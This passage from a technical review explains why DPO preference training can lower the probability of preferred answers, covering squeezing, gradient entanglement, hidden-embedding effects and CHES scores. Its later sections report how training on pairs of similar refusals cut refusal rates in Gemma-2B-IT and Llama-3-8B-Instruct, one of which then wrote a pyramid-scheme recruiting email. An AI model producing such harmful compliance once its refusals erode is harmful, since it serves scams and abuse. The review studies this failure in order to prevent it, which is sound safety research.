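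Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They proved that when a single update pushes down one option in a softmax classifier with fixed input features, that option always loses probability and the most likely of the other options always gains. If the starting distribution is flat, the other options share the gain equally, but if one option dominates, nearly all the others lose probability.

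The effect is worse when the rejected token is already unlikely. Such a token has almost no probability to lose, yet the push against it is close to full strength, so most of the leading token's gain comes from the other tokens. Pushing down "sunny", which starts at 90%, is only a tenth as strong, and all three other tokens gain. Ren and Sutherland simulated the same contrast with 50 classes, where the model initially favored classes 5 to 11. A push against class 11, the most likely, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10. A push against class 42, which started at about 0.001%, raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including the three next most likely.

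Training can also lower the probability of rejected text more than the preference requires. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls it "valley collapse" when training disproportionately suppresses regions that already had low probability. In the four-token example, "grey" loses 84% of its probability, while "warm" loses 54%.

Off-policy data, meaning answers that people or other models wrote, are likely to contain many tokens to which the trained model assigns low probability. Ren and Sutherland's analysis therefore gives a reason to sample answers from the model itself.

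### What the upward push changes

Whenever DPO pushes one answer down, it also pushes another up. If "warm" is the preferred token and "grey" the rejected one, the changes proportional to $p_i$ cancel, so the update raises the logit of "warm" by 1, lowers that of "grey" by 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. As the table shows, the probability of "warm" then rises from 0.06 to 0.149, and that of "sunny" falls.

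When two answers differ at a single position and each logit can move freely, a small step changes the preferred token's log-probability in proportion to $1 - p_w + p_l$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens. This quantity is never negative, so squeezing cannot lower the preferred token's probability at that position.

Any fall in the preferred answer's probability must therefore come from something the four-token example leaves out. One possibility is that the two pushes no longer cancel exactly once the answers diverge, because every later token then has a different context. Another is that the tokens share representations, so training cannot move one logit without moving others.

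Training can lower the probability of a token that both answers contain if the token appears in different contexts. Suppose the preferred answer is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment". The model gives "sentiment" a probability of 80% after "Positive" and 60% after "Negative", and for simplicity there is only one alternative token. If the network represents the two contexts so similarly that any change to the logits applies in both, raising the preferred answer's probability adds 0.2 to the logit of "sentiment", and lowering the rejected answer's probability subtracts 0.4. The alternative's logit moves by the opposite amounts. After a step of size 1, the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" has dropped from 80% to about 73%.

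In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) also found that squeezing cancels when the upward and downward pushes share a context, and tested whether it returns when they do not. The test used a small model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16 and fixed random features. Ren trained it on random sequences, some with upward pushes and some with downward ones. Upward pushes alone made the predictions flatter, and adding downward pushes of equal strength made them more peaked. Because the sequences were random, the peaks must come from how the pushes accumulate, not from any preference in the data. Upward pushes spread over many tokens, while each downward push moves probability toward whichever token is already most likely.

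### Squeezing in language models

To test for the effect in real models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two smaller Qwen1.5 models. They used 5,000 preference pairs from either Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data or UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by a language model. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the log-probabilities of text outside the training pairs, such as rephrasings of both answers, replies to other questions and random strings of words.

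During DPO, the margin grew while the log-probabilities of all these kinds of text eventually fell. Preferred answers fell more slowly than their rephrasings, and rejected answers fell faster than theirs. Rephrasings of preferred answers also fell more slowly than rephrasings of rejected ones. This pattern fits two opposing pushes that spill over onto similar text.

Everything Ren and Sutherland tracked was losing probability, so something else had to be gaining it. At each position in a preferred answer, they took the logarithm of the highest probability the model gave to any next token, then added up these logarithms. Over eight epochs this sum rose from −113 to −63. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning with a similar learning rate had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers themselves from −130 to −90.

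The rise in the sum shows that the model's predictions became more peaked, as squeezing predicts. It does not show that the probability went to the tokens that were most likely at the start, because Ren and Sutherland identified the top token again at each measurement. A token that started as the third most likely and later became the most likely would also raise the sum.

Ren and Sutherland also varied the length of supervised fine-tuning before DPO, using zero, one or ten epochs. After longer fine-tuning, the log-probabilities fell faster during DPO. They attribute this to fine-tuning on preferred answers, which makes the model's predictions more peaked and rejected answers less probable. But the KL identity of Rafailov and colleagues also predicts a fall after such fine-tuning, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

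Ren and Sutherland ran a more direct test by varying how probable the rejected answers were before DPO. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen1.5-1.8B on only the preferred answers and another on both the preferred and the rejected answers, then gave both copies the same DPO training. In the second copy, the tracked text lost probability more slowly and the peaks grew less, as the theory predicts.

After DPO, the second copy also wrote better answers than the first, although its answers had been slightly worse before. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the second copy's answers in 47% of comparisons before DPO, and in 65%, 69% and 67% after two, four and six epochs. Claude 3 Haiku also preferred them in 47% before DPO, and in 52%, 60% and 54% after the same numbers of epochs. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge. The second copy had also trained on twice as many answers, so some of its advantage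 may come from the extra text.

### Gradient entanglement

The squeezing calculation follows logits at one position, but an answer's probability depends on all the parameters of the network. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe the interaction between two whole answers. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability with respect to the parameters and $g_l$ the gradient for the rejected answer. After one small step of gradient descent on the DPO loss,

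$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\right)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times the pair's weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ measures how far a parameter change that helps one answer also helps the other. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement.

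Suppose $g_w$ has length 3, $g_l$ has length 5, and their inner product is 12. The preferred answer's log-probability changes by $9 - 12 = -3$ units and the rejected answer's by $12 - 25 = -13$. Both fall, but the margin widens because the rejected answer falls further. If the two lengths are swapped, the changes become +13 and +3, so both answers rise. If the inner product is below 9, the smaller of the two squared lengths, the preferred answer rises and the rejected one falls. To this approximation, the rejected answer cannot rise while the preferred one falls.

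Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer had a larger gradient than the preferred one, which makes the probabilities of both answers more likely to fall together. This fits with squeezing, because unlikely tokens tend to contribute more to the gradient.

The two directions both occurred when they trained models to summarize Reddit posts and measured log-probabilities on held-out examples. With Llama-3 8B, preferred and rejected answers both lost probability. With Mistral 7B, both gained overall, especially toward the end of training. A training run can therefore widen the margin while making rejected answers more likely, which matters if the purpose is to stop a model from writing them. (In a comparison of loss functions on the same data and model, Yuan and colleagues describe DPO as lowering both probabilities, so the direction may depend on the stretch of training.)

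To find out what makes the gradients align, they trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The two answers in each pair were identical except for the word "positive" or "negative", and the datasets differed in how much text came after that word. The preferred answer gained probability when the label was the whole answer, lost probability when one more word followed, and lost more when a longer phrase followed. The gradients for the contrasting words pointed in somewhat opposite directions, while those for the identical words after them were closely aligned. The shared tokens therefore caused the entanglement, as in the "Positive sentiment" example above.

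According to the formula, the preferred answer's probability should fall only when $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, but in this experiment it fell in the datasets with extra text even though this condition was not met. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, not an optimizer such as Adam. The experiment is stronger evidence for the link between shared text and falling probabilities than for the exact threshold.

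### How token embeddings can reverse the upward push

In the sentiment experiment, the preferred token's probability rose for one-word answers, as in the four-token example. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that it fell in larger models. They used prompts asking OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B whether they agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned the models on the preferred one-token replies, then ran DPO on a single prompt, repeating this with ten different prompts for each pair of tokens.

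The preferred token's probability fell by at least 21 percentage points in every run. When "Yes" was preferred over "No", the average probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to a low of 3% during training in Llama-3-8B, from 96% to 27% in OLMo-1B and from 99% to 77% in Gemma-2B. Similar falls occurred without the initial fine-tuning and with the IPO loss. Likelihood displacement therefore does not require interference between pairs, multi-token answers or prior fine-tuning.

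Razin and colleagues explain the falls by the way a model computes logits. From the text so far, the network calculates a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ also has a vector of its own, the unembedding $W_z$, and its logit is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$. DPO can change a logit by changing either vector. An update to the unembeddings alone moves only the logits of the preferred and rejected tokens, as in the four-token example. But an update to $h$ moves it in the direction $W_{w} - W_{l}$, from the rejected token's unembedding toward the preferred token's, and this changes the logit of every token $z$ by an amount proportional to

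$$\langle W_z,\; W_{w} - W_{l}\rangle$$

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the unembeddings are (1, 0) for "good", (2, 1) for "great" and (−2, 0) for "bad". Training the model to prefer "good" over "great" moves $h$ in the direction (−1, −1). Per unit of movement, the logit of "good" changes by −1, that of "great" by −3 and that of "bad" by +2. If the probabilities start at 90%, 5% and 5%, half a unit of movement changes them to 79%, 2% and 20%. The model now ranks "good" further above "great", but "good" has lost probability to "bad", which appears in no training pair.

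This happens because the unembedding vectors of "good" and "great" point in similar directions. In Razin and colleagues' theorem for one-token answers, the training update's effect on the preferred token's log-probability becomes more negative as the inner product $\langle W_{w}, W_{l}\rangle$ grows, where $W_{w}$ and $W_{l}$ are the unembedding vectors of the preferred and dispreferred tokens. It also becomes more negative when the vectors of other tokens, particularly likely ones, align with $W_{w} - W_{l}$.

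Yuan and colleagues proved that the preferred token's probability rises in the one-token case, but their proof holds the hidden embeddings $h$ fixed. That resolves the conflict between the theorems but not the one between the experiments, since "positive" and "negative" are no more obviously different than "yes" and "no". The two experiments used different models, prompts and amounts of data, and any of these could account for the conflicting results.

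### The CHES score

For answers with several tokens, the hidden embeddings at different positions also interact. Razin and colleagues condensed this effect into a measure of how similar two answers are to a given model, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Write $H_w$ for the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ for the same sum over the rejected answer. Then

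$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A high CHES score predicts that training on the pair will lower the preferred answer's probability. The score's formula has the same shape as the condition for gradient entanglement, with sums of hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The two are similar because, for gradients with respect to the unembeddings alone, $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is a sum of inner products between hidden embeddings, each multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. The CHES score sets all these coefficients to one. Razin and colleagues justify this simplification by noting that most of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they examined.

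The theory behind the score uses the unconstrained features model, which treats the hidden embedding of every possible piece of text as a separate trainable parameter, so updating one embedding leaves the others unchanged. In an actual network, the same layers compute all the embeddings, so an update for one text can change the embeddings of others. The theory also assumes a learning rate small enough that training follows a smooth path.

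Razin and colleagues tested the score by computing it for every pair in UltraFeedback and in AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset. They took groups of 512 pairs from the lowest scores, the highest scores and three points in between, and trained a separate model on each group. In every model on UltraFeedback, the higher a group's scores, the more probability its preferred answers lost. Preferred answers in the low-scoring groups gained probability. The results on AlpacaFarm were similar.

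Two other measures of similarity did little to predict whether preferred answers would lose probability. These were edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and the inner product of the answers' final hidden embeddings. In nearly all the groups that Razin and colleagues formed with these measures, the preferred answers gained probability.

Length may partly explain the score's success. Hidden embeddings in current models mostly point in similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between the two answers' embeddings were positive. A longer rejected answer therefore adds more positive terms to $\langle H_w, H_l\rangle$ and raises the score. High-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected answers, and neither rival measure was a simple difference in length. Razin and colleagues later filtered training data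 with a length-corrected CHES score.

### When an answer's winning rate is higher than the model implies

Preferred answers may also lose probability because the model overestimates how often they win. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) compare each answer's true and implied winning rates. The true rate is the average probability that a judge prefers the answer to those it is paired with in the data. The implied rate is the average probability that the model's implicit rewards predict for the same comparisons. According to their theorem, a gradient step raises an answer's probability when the true rate is higher than the implied rate and lowers it when the true rate is lower. The change grows with the gap between the rates and with how often the answer appears in the data.

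Suppose an answer wins 60% of its comparisons, but the model's implicit rewards imply a 75% win rate. The next training update should lower the answer's probability, even though it is preferred in most of its pairs. This correction is desirable because the implied win rate was too high.

In typical preference data, however, each answer appears in a single pair with a single label. The preferred answer's observed winning rate is then 100%, while the implied rate is always lower, so by the theorem the probability of every preferred answer should rise at every step. Kim and colleagues found that this held when they trained on one pair for one step. The preferred answer's probability rose, the rejected answer's fell, and the probability of most other text barely changed. An answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many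 preferred answers became less likely.

They attribute the difference to semantic correlation, meaning that an update for one pair also changes the probabilities of similar answers in other pairs. Their formula omits this effect because it contains the square of an answer's own gradient but no inner products between the gradients of different answers. This interference could also explain why the probability of an easy pair's preferred answer keeps falling late in training. Sasaki and Sato found that easy pairs stop contributing to the updates once their weights approach zero, but updates for harder pairs can still change the probabilities of their answers.

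The theorem also leaves out the requirement that probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example of three answers with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, suppose the data compare each pair equally often. The middle answer then wins half of its comparisons. By symmetry, the model's implied win rate for it stays at half throughout training, so the theorem predicts no change. Yet the optimal policy lowers its probability from 33% to 12%. The rule holds for an answer's unnormalized score, which can move differently from its probability.

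### Curvature in logit space

A 2026 analysis describes squeezing through the curvature of the loss. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same simplified classifier as Ren and Sutherland, with fixed features and a trainable final layer. They follow the residual $g = p - e_y$, the difference between the model's probabilities and a target that puts all probability on token $y$. After one gradient step,

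$$g_{\text{new}} \approx (I - \eta\mu H)\,g, \qquad H = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ is the squared length of the feature vector, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the residual by $1 - \eta\mu\lambda$.

An upward push has a positive $\eta$ and shrinks the residual, while a downward push amounts to a negative $\eta$ and makes the residual grow. Both changes are fastest along directions where the curvature $\lambda$ is high. In the four-token example, the direction of highest curvature moves probability toward "sunny", taking about 69% of it from "warm", 24% from "mild" and 7% from "grey". This is why a push against "grey" takes so much probability from "warm".

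If high curvature drives the growth, a method that penalizes curvature should reduce it. Luo and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which steers training toward flatter regions by calculating each update from the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, SAM raised the probability of preferred answers compared with ordinary training, slowed the fall in the probability of rejected ones, and kept the model's most confident predictions from becoming more probable.

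Logits-SAM, a version of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) that needs less compute, perturbs only the output layer. It raised Pythia-2.8B's win rate against human-preferred answers from 56.4% to 60.5% on Anthropic's dialogue data. The gain depended on the size of the perturbation. On Reddit summaries, the best setting raised the same win rate from 34.8% to 36.6%, but settings ten times smaller or larger lowered it. In Mistral-7B, the total curvature in the logits fell by only about 5%, and SAM may help for reasons largely unrelated to squeezing.

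### Which predictions separate these explanations

These analyses all approximate the same gradient step and differ mostly in which of its effects they keep. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is the most general form. If each logit moves freely, as in the four-token example, the inner product for "warm" and "grey" is 0.74, which explains the squeezing of "warm". The squared length of the gradient for "warm" is 1.69, so the upward push exceeds the downward push when both act at the same position. The curvature analysis describes the same squeezing in other coordinates. Razin and colleagues add the movement of hidden embeddings, while Kim and colleagues' rule drops the interactions between answers.

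The explanations lead to different predictions when the preferred token is already the most probable one. Squeezing should then move probability toward it. But in Razin and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3-8B, the probability of the preferred token "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%. Movement of the hidden embedding can produce this drop, but squeezing alone and the winning-rate rule cannot.

Fine-tuning the model to make rejected answers more likely before DPO is a better test of squeezing. It should slow the fall in the probability of other text, and it did in Ren and Sutherland's experiment. The CHES score does not include the rejected answer's probability, so it predicts a benefit only if the extra fine-tuning also changes the hidden embeddings in a way that lowers the score. Nobody appears to have measured CHES scores before and after such fine-tuning, which would show whether the two explanations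 describe separate causes.

It is also unclear how much literal overlap between the answers matters. In the sentiment experiment, adding identical words after the contrasting one made the preferred answer's probability fall further. But in UltraFeedback, the edit distance between the answers hardly predicted which preferred answers would become less likely. Both results could hold if overlap matters mainly when two answers are nearly identical, as in the artificial sentiment data, and similarity in the model's hidden embeddings matters more for ordinary answers, which rarely share long stretches of text.

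## Where the lost probability goes and when refusals break

If the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must gain probability. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

Suppose training lowers the probability of the preferred answer, "Paris is the capital", from 30% to 5%. The model might write "The capital is Paris" instead, and users will not notice any difference, or it might write "The capital is Lyon", which means training has damaged it. The preferred answer's log-probability falls by the same amount in both cases, and the margin may be the same too, so someone has to read what the model writes to tell them apart.

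Ren and Sutherland tracked rephrasings of preferred answers during DPO and found that these lost probability too. The lost probability therefore does not simply move to equivalent wordings, and the fact that long answers have many such wordings does not show that most displacement is benign.

### When the opposite answer gains

Razin and colleagues' experiments with one-token answers make it easy to trace where the probability goes. The models had to accept or reject statements, some of which held that the ends justify the means. Fine-tuning before DPO taught the models to answer those statements with "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps", chosen at random, and the rest with "Yes", "Sure" or a similar word. Each DPO run then lasted 100 updates.

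When the two tokens in a pair were opposites, as when "Yes" was preferred over "No", the notable gains in probability went to other forms of the preferred token, such as "yes" or "Yes" with a space before it. Tokens with a different or opposite meaning also gained when the two tokens in the pair had similar meanings.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall of the preferred token | Worse tokens that gained |
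|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | "Yes" and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% to 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

OLMo-1B is the clearest case. It was being trained to prefer one negative answer over another, but it became much more likely to answer "Yes". In all eight runs where the loss fell steadily, "Yes" was among the three tokens that had gained the most probability after five updates, with an average gain of 40 percentage points.

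The reversal did not last. After 25 updates, "no" with a space before it had gained 90 points, and "Yes" was no longer among the top three in any run. The reversal was also temporary with the IPO loss, where "Yes" had gained 50 points after 25 updates but "no" dominated by the end. In Gemma-2B without prior fine-tuning, "Yes" was among the top gainers in seven of ten runs after five updates, but "No" had overtaken it by update 25. The other two models showed no gains for opposite tokens without prior fine-tuning.

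The evidence from the other two rows of the table is weaker. In Gemma-2B, "yes" was an early top gainer in two runs out of ten and "Yeah" in one. In Llama-3-8B, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" each appeared in one run out of five. Each fall in the table is the largest drop between any two points in a run, averaged across runs, and the preferred token had often risen steeply before it fell. By the last update, the probability of "No" in Gemma-2B was 84 percentage points higher than before DPO, and that of "Sure" in Llama-3-8B was 86 points higher. Neither case counts as displacement under Razin and colleagues' formal definition, which compares the model before and after training.

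Whether the early reversal matters in practice depends on how long training lasts. A hundred updates on one prompt is far more than a normal run makes, since each pair usually appears once or a few times. The first few updates may therefore be a better guide to real training than the last ones, although in a real run the updates for other pairs also affect the result.

Razin and colleagues explain the reversal by the direction in which DPO moves the hidden embedding, which is the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. They split this direction into a part along the preferred token's unembedding and a part at right angles to it. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the first part had a length of 0.16 and the second 3.14. Nearly all of the movement therefore had no effect on the logit of "No" but could raise the logits of other tokens. The subtraction cancels what the two unembeddings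 have in common, which for "No" and "Never" may include their negative meaning.

This explains how an opposite token can gain probability, but it doesn't predict when one will. In Llama-3-8B, the part at right angles was relatively larger when "Yes" was preferred over "No", where the gains were benign, than when "Sure" was preferred over "Yes". The outcome also depends on which other tokens lie in that direction.

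### Text that exaggerates the difference

For longer answers, Fisch and colleagues worked out where the probability goes in a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. The model has one score per token, $\theta_i$, and gives an answer $y$ a probability proportional to

$$e^{\,c(y)\cdot\theta}$$

where $c(y)$ counts how often each token occurs in $y$. All scores start at zero. If the two answers in a pair have the same length, every DPO update moves the scores in the direction of $\Delta = c(y_w) - c(y_l)$, the difference in token counts. After any amount of training, the scores are therefore $\tau\Delta$ for some number $\tau$ that keeps growing. Tokens that occur equally often in both answers keep a score of zero.

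In an example with a five-word vocabulary, "the film was good" is preferred over "the film was bad". Training raises the score of "good" to $\tau$ and lowers the score of "bad" to $-\tau$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probabilities of three four-word strings change as follows.

| $\tau$ | Margin | "the film was good" | "the film was bad" | "good good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
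| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.22% | 0.08% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.06% | 0.001% | 24% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.00003% | almost 0 | 92% |

The preferred answer's probability rises a little at first and then collapses, and the lost probability moves to a string that only repeats the word that most distinguishes the two answers. Fisch and colleagues prove that, in general, the preferred answer's disadvantage relative to such a string never shrinks as training continues.

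The margin in the last row is only 1.0, which implies a 73% preference for the chosen response. Real judges might well prefer it that often, yet the model already writes nonsense. Displacement can therefore be severe without an inflated margin, at least in a model this simple.

A real language model can make "good" more likely after "the film was" without making it more likely everywhere, so it doesn't have to repeat one word. But it may still favor text that exaggerates whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones.

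### Probability on sequences nobody judged

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes an experiment small enough to track every possible output. A recurrent neural network chose one of three actions at each of three steps, which gives 27 possible sequences. The researchers trained it to imitate three of these sequences. They then trained it on a single preference between two of those three, using DPO, IPO or SLiC with $\beta$ set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

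All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to a few sequences outside the preference data, and the preferred sequence could lose much of its own. The pattern was similar at each value of $\beta$, but the results were noisy. In one DPO run the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, and three repetitions divided the probability differently. This variation would be expected from a loss with many equally good solutions, because small chance differences in training determine which one the model reaches.

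The unseen sequences in this experiment had no assigned quality. The experiment therefore shows that probability can move to unjudged outputs, but not whether the shift is harmless. Refusals are a better test, because a judge can usually tell whether a model has declined a dangerous request or carried it out.

### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. They took their prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of 450 such requests. After dropping 15, they used about 370 for training and the rest for testing.

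For each prompt, the model to be trained wrote two answers, and a separate judge model labeled each one as a refusal or not. A refusal always beat an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a general-purpose reward model chose the winner. DPO then ran for one pass over the pairs, about a dozen updates, with $\beta$ at 0.1.

Both models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. The label on such a pair records only which refusal the reward model scored higher.

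DPO lowered the loss but made both models less safe. On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both rates fell similarly on the test prompts. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had twice refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after DPO.

The data contained no harmless requests, and the only consistent rule in the labels was that refusing is better than complying, so the common trade-off in safety training between helpfulness and more refusals cannot explain this result. Choosing the winner at random when both answers refused or both complied led to similar results, so the reward model's scoring of those pairs cannot explain it either.

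The average log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 59.2 in Gemma-2B-IT and 48.1 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Razin and colleagues conclude that probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers, much as it had moved from "No" to "Yes" in OLMo-1B.

A further test complicates this parallel. The researchers trained the models separately on pairs of refusals and on pairs of harmful answers. Refusal rates fell in both cases, as they had with the full dataset. If displacement simply favored the opposite of the preferred answer, training on pairs of harmful answers should have made the models refuse more often.

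One possible explanation for both results is that neither kind of pair contains information about whether to refuse. Whatever the two answers in a pair share largely cancels in the loss, so nothing keeps the refusal rate steady while training changes the model in other ways. Chat models typically learn to refuse late in training, after they have learned to continue almost any text, and broad changes to the model may undo this later learning first. Razin and colleagues cite earlier findings that ordinary fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data can also weaken refusals.

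Stock phrases may add to the problem. Refusals are often short and formulaic, so a sentence such as "I can't help with that" may be the preferred answer to one prompt and the rejected answer to another. Razin and colleagues show, in their analysis of training on several pairs, that such conflicts further lower the probability of preferred answers.

The learning rate was also fairly high. Razin and colleagues used the largest rate that still lowered the loss over the pass, ten times the rate in the *Scaling Laws* experiments with the same optimizer. A smaller rate might have lowered refusals less.

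### What filtering the pairs changed

If pairs with similar answers cause the damage, removing them should prevent it. Razin and colleagues ranked the training pairs by length-corrected CHES score, the measure of similarity based on hidden embeddings, and trained only on the 5% with the lowest scores. For comparison, they trained on all the pairs but added a fine-tuning term that directly rewards making preferred answers more likely. They also trained on "gold" pairs. A variety of other models had written the answers in these pairs, and people had labeled one answer to each prompt as a refusal and the other as harmful.

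| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| All pairs, with fine-tuning term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| Lowest 5% by CHES score | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the fine-tuning term |

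Filtering raised refusal rates more than the fine-tuning term did, even though the preferred answers still lost a great deal of probability after filtering. In Gemma-2B-IT, they lost about three quarters as much as in the run that damaged the model. The fine-tuning term, by contrast, raised the probability of the exact answers in the data. So a fall in the preferred answer's probability does not in itself make a model less safe. After filtering, the probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement harmless.

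The filtered set held only about 18 pairs (5% of 370), too few to fill a single batch of 32, so one pass over it updates the model far fewer times than a pass over the full data. Some of the protection may therefore come from training less. But training less cannot explain why refusal rates rose above their starting level, so the models must have learned something about refusing from the selected pairs.

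The high-scoring pairs were mostly the ones a person would have picked. Pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. A developer could get part of the benefit by discarding every pair in which the judge model gives both answers the same label, without calculating any embeddings.

Few pairs probably contained exactly one refusal. If 74.4% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were refusals and more than 70% of its pairs contained two, then fewer than 9% of its pairs contained exactly one. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 21% for Gemma-2B-IT. Both limits are approximate because the models sampled the pairs with slightly more randomness than the answers used to measure refusal rates. This scarcity may be why filtering worked as well with 15% of the pairs as with 5%, while refusal rates dropped again when Razin and colleagues kept more.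 Beyond 15%, nearly every added pair would have contained either two refusals or none.

The largest stable learning rate for the gold pairs was a fifth of the rate for the other runs, so their success could be due to both the lower rate and clearer contrasts.

### Preference training that improves safety

DPO can also make models refuse kinds of harmful requests that were missing from its training data. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) wrote roughly 44,000 prompts that try to trick a model into producing hate speech against one of 16 minority groups. They used DPO to train a one-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs in which the preferred response was a refusal written by Google's Gemini and the rejected response was the Llama model's own harmful answer.

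In one run they left out every prompt about Native Americans and then tested the model on about 2,000 of them. The share of safe answers rose from 32% to 73%. In another they left out one strategy for tricking the model, which presents the hateful claim as an exercise in logic. The share of safe answers to prompts that used it rose from 6% to 39%.

The first result shows that the model did not just memorize which groups to protect. However, the held-out prompts differed from the training prompts only in their target, and used the same tricks and settings. Brito and colleagues also did not test harmless prompts, and a model that refused nearly everything would score well on this test. They do not report how the probabilities of the preferred answers changed, so displacement may have occurred here too, with the probability going to other refusals.

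In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training transferred to separate benchmarks. They trained three seven-billion-parameter models on 20,000 pairs. Half of the prompts were unsafe, and each of these had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. The other half were harmless and had ordinary preference labels.

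On StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful instructions, standard DPO raised the share of safe answers from 81% to 84% in Qwen2-7B-Instruct, from 47% to 70% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 68% to 79% in Vicuna-7B. On the unsafe half of another benchmark, XSTest, the score rose by 4 points for Mistral and 1.5 for Vicuna but fell by 1 point for Qwen. Two of the three models became less safe against one automated attack.

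Zhao and colleagues also estimated how strongly each answer in a pair depended on the prompt, based on how much the prompt reduced the model's uncertainty about the next token. They then split the pairs into a half where this dependence was similar for both answers and a half where it differed more. Training on the second half produced larger margins but slightly less safe models than training on the first half. For Mistral, the share of safe answers was 1.3 points lower on StrongReject and 4 points lower on XSTest.

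### Which pairs put refusals at risk

These results are consistent with the refusal experiment, because Brito and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues paired every unsafe prompt with one safe and one unsafe answer. Such a pair trains the model to refuse instead of comply. If the preferred refusal loses probability, other refusals are likely to gain, because the update also pushes down compliance, the main alternative. When both answers are refusals, the update does not push compliance down, so it can gain probability too.

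The strongest evidence that this contrast matters comes from Razin and colleagues' own comparisons, which used the same models and the same source of prompts throughout. The other two studies differ from theirs in the models, the size of the datasets and who wrote the answers, among other things, so comparing across the studies can't isolate a cause.

Not every pair needs such a contrast. Half of Zhao and colleagues' data were ordinary preferences on harmless prompts, where the two answers may often be similar, and safety on StrongReject still improved. Displacement seems most likely to cause a safety failure when most pairs on unsafe prompts contain two answers of the same kind and nothing else in training rewards refusing. Razin and colleagues note that developers have used direct preference methods successfully on many models, and that displacement may usually be benign when the goal is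 to follow ordinary instructions. Their two models had at most eight billion parameters, so the size of the effect in much larger models is uncertain.

This condition makes it harder to choose between on-policy and off-policy data. The squeezing effect is a reason to train on the model's own answers, but a model that usually refuses will mostly produce pairs of refusals. The gold pairs came from other models and still protected refusals, which suggests that a clear contrast between the answers can matter more than which model wrote them. Sampling each prompt until the model produces both a refusal and a harmful answer might give on-policy pairs with a clear contrast, though some prompts would never yield such a pair.

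The problem could grow over repeated rounds of online DPO, which Mistral used for Ministral 3. As a model becomes safer, a larger share of its pairs on unsafe prompts will contain two refusals. A procedure that improved safety in the first round could therefore erode it in a later one, unless developers remove those pairs or add examples that contrast refusing with complying.

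## Why trained models write longer answers

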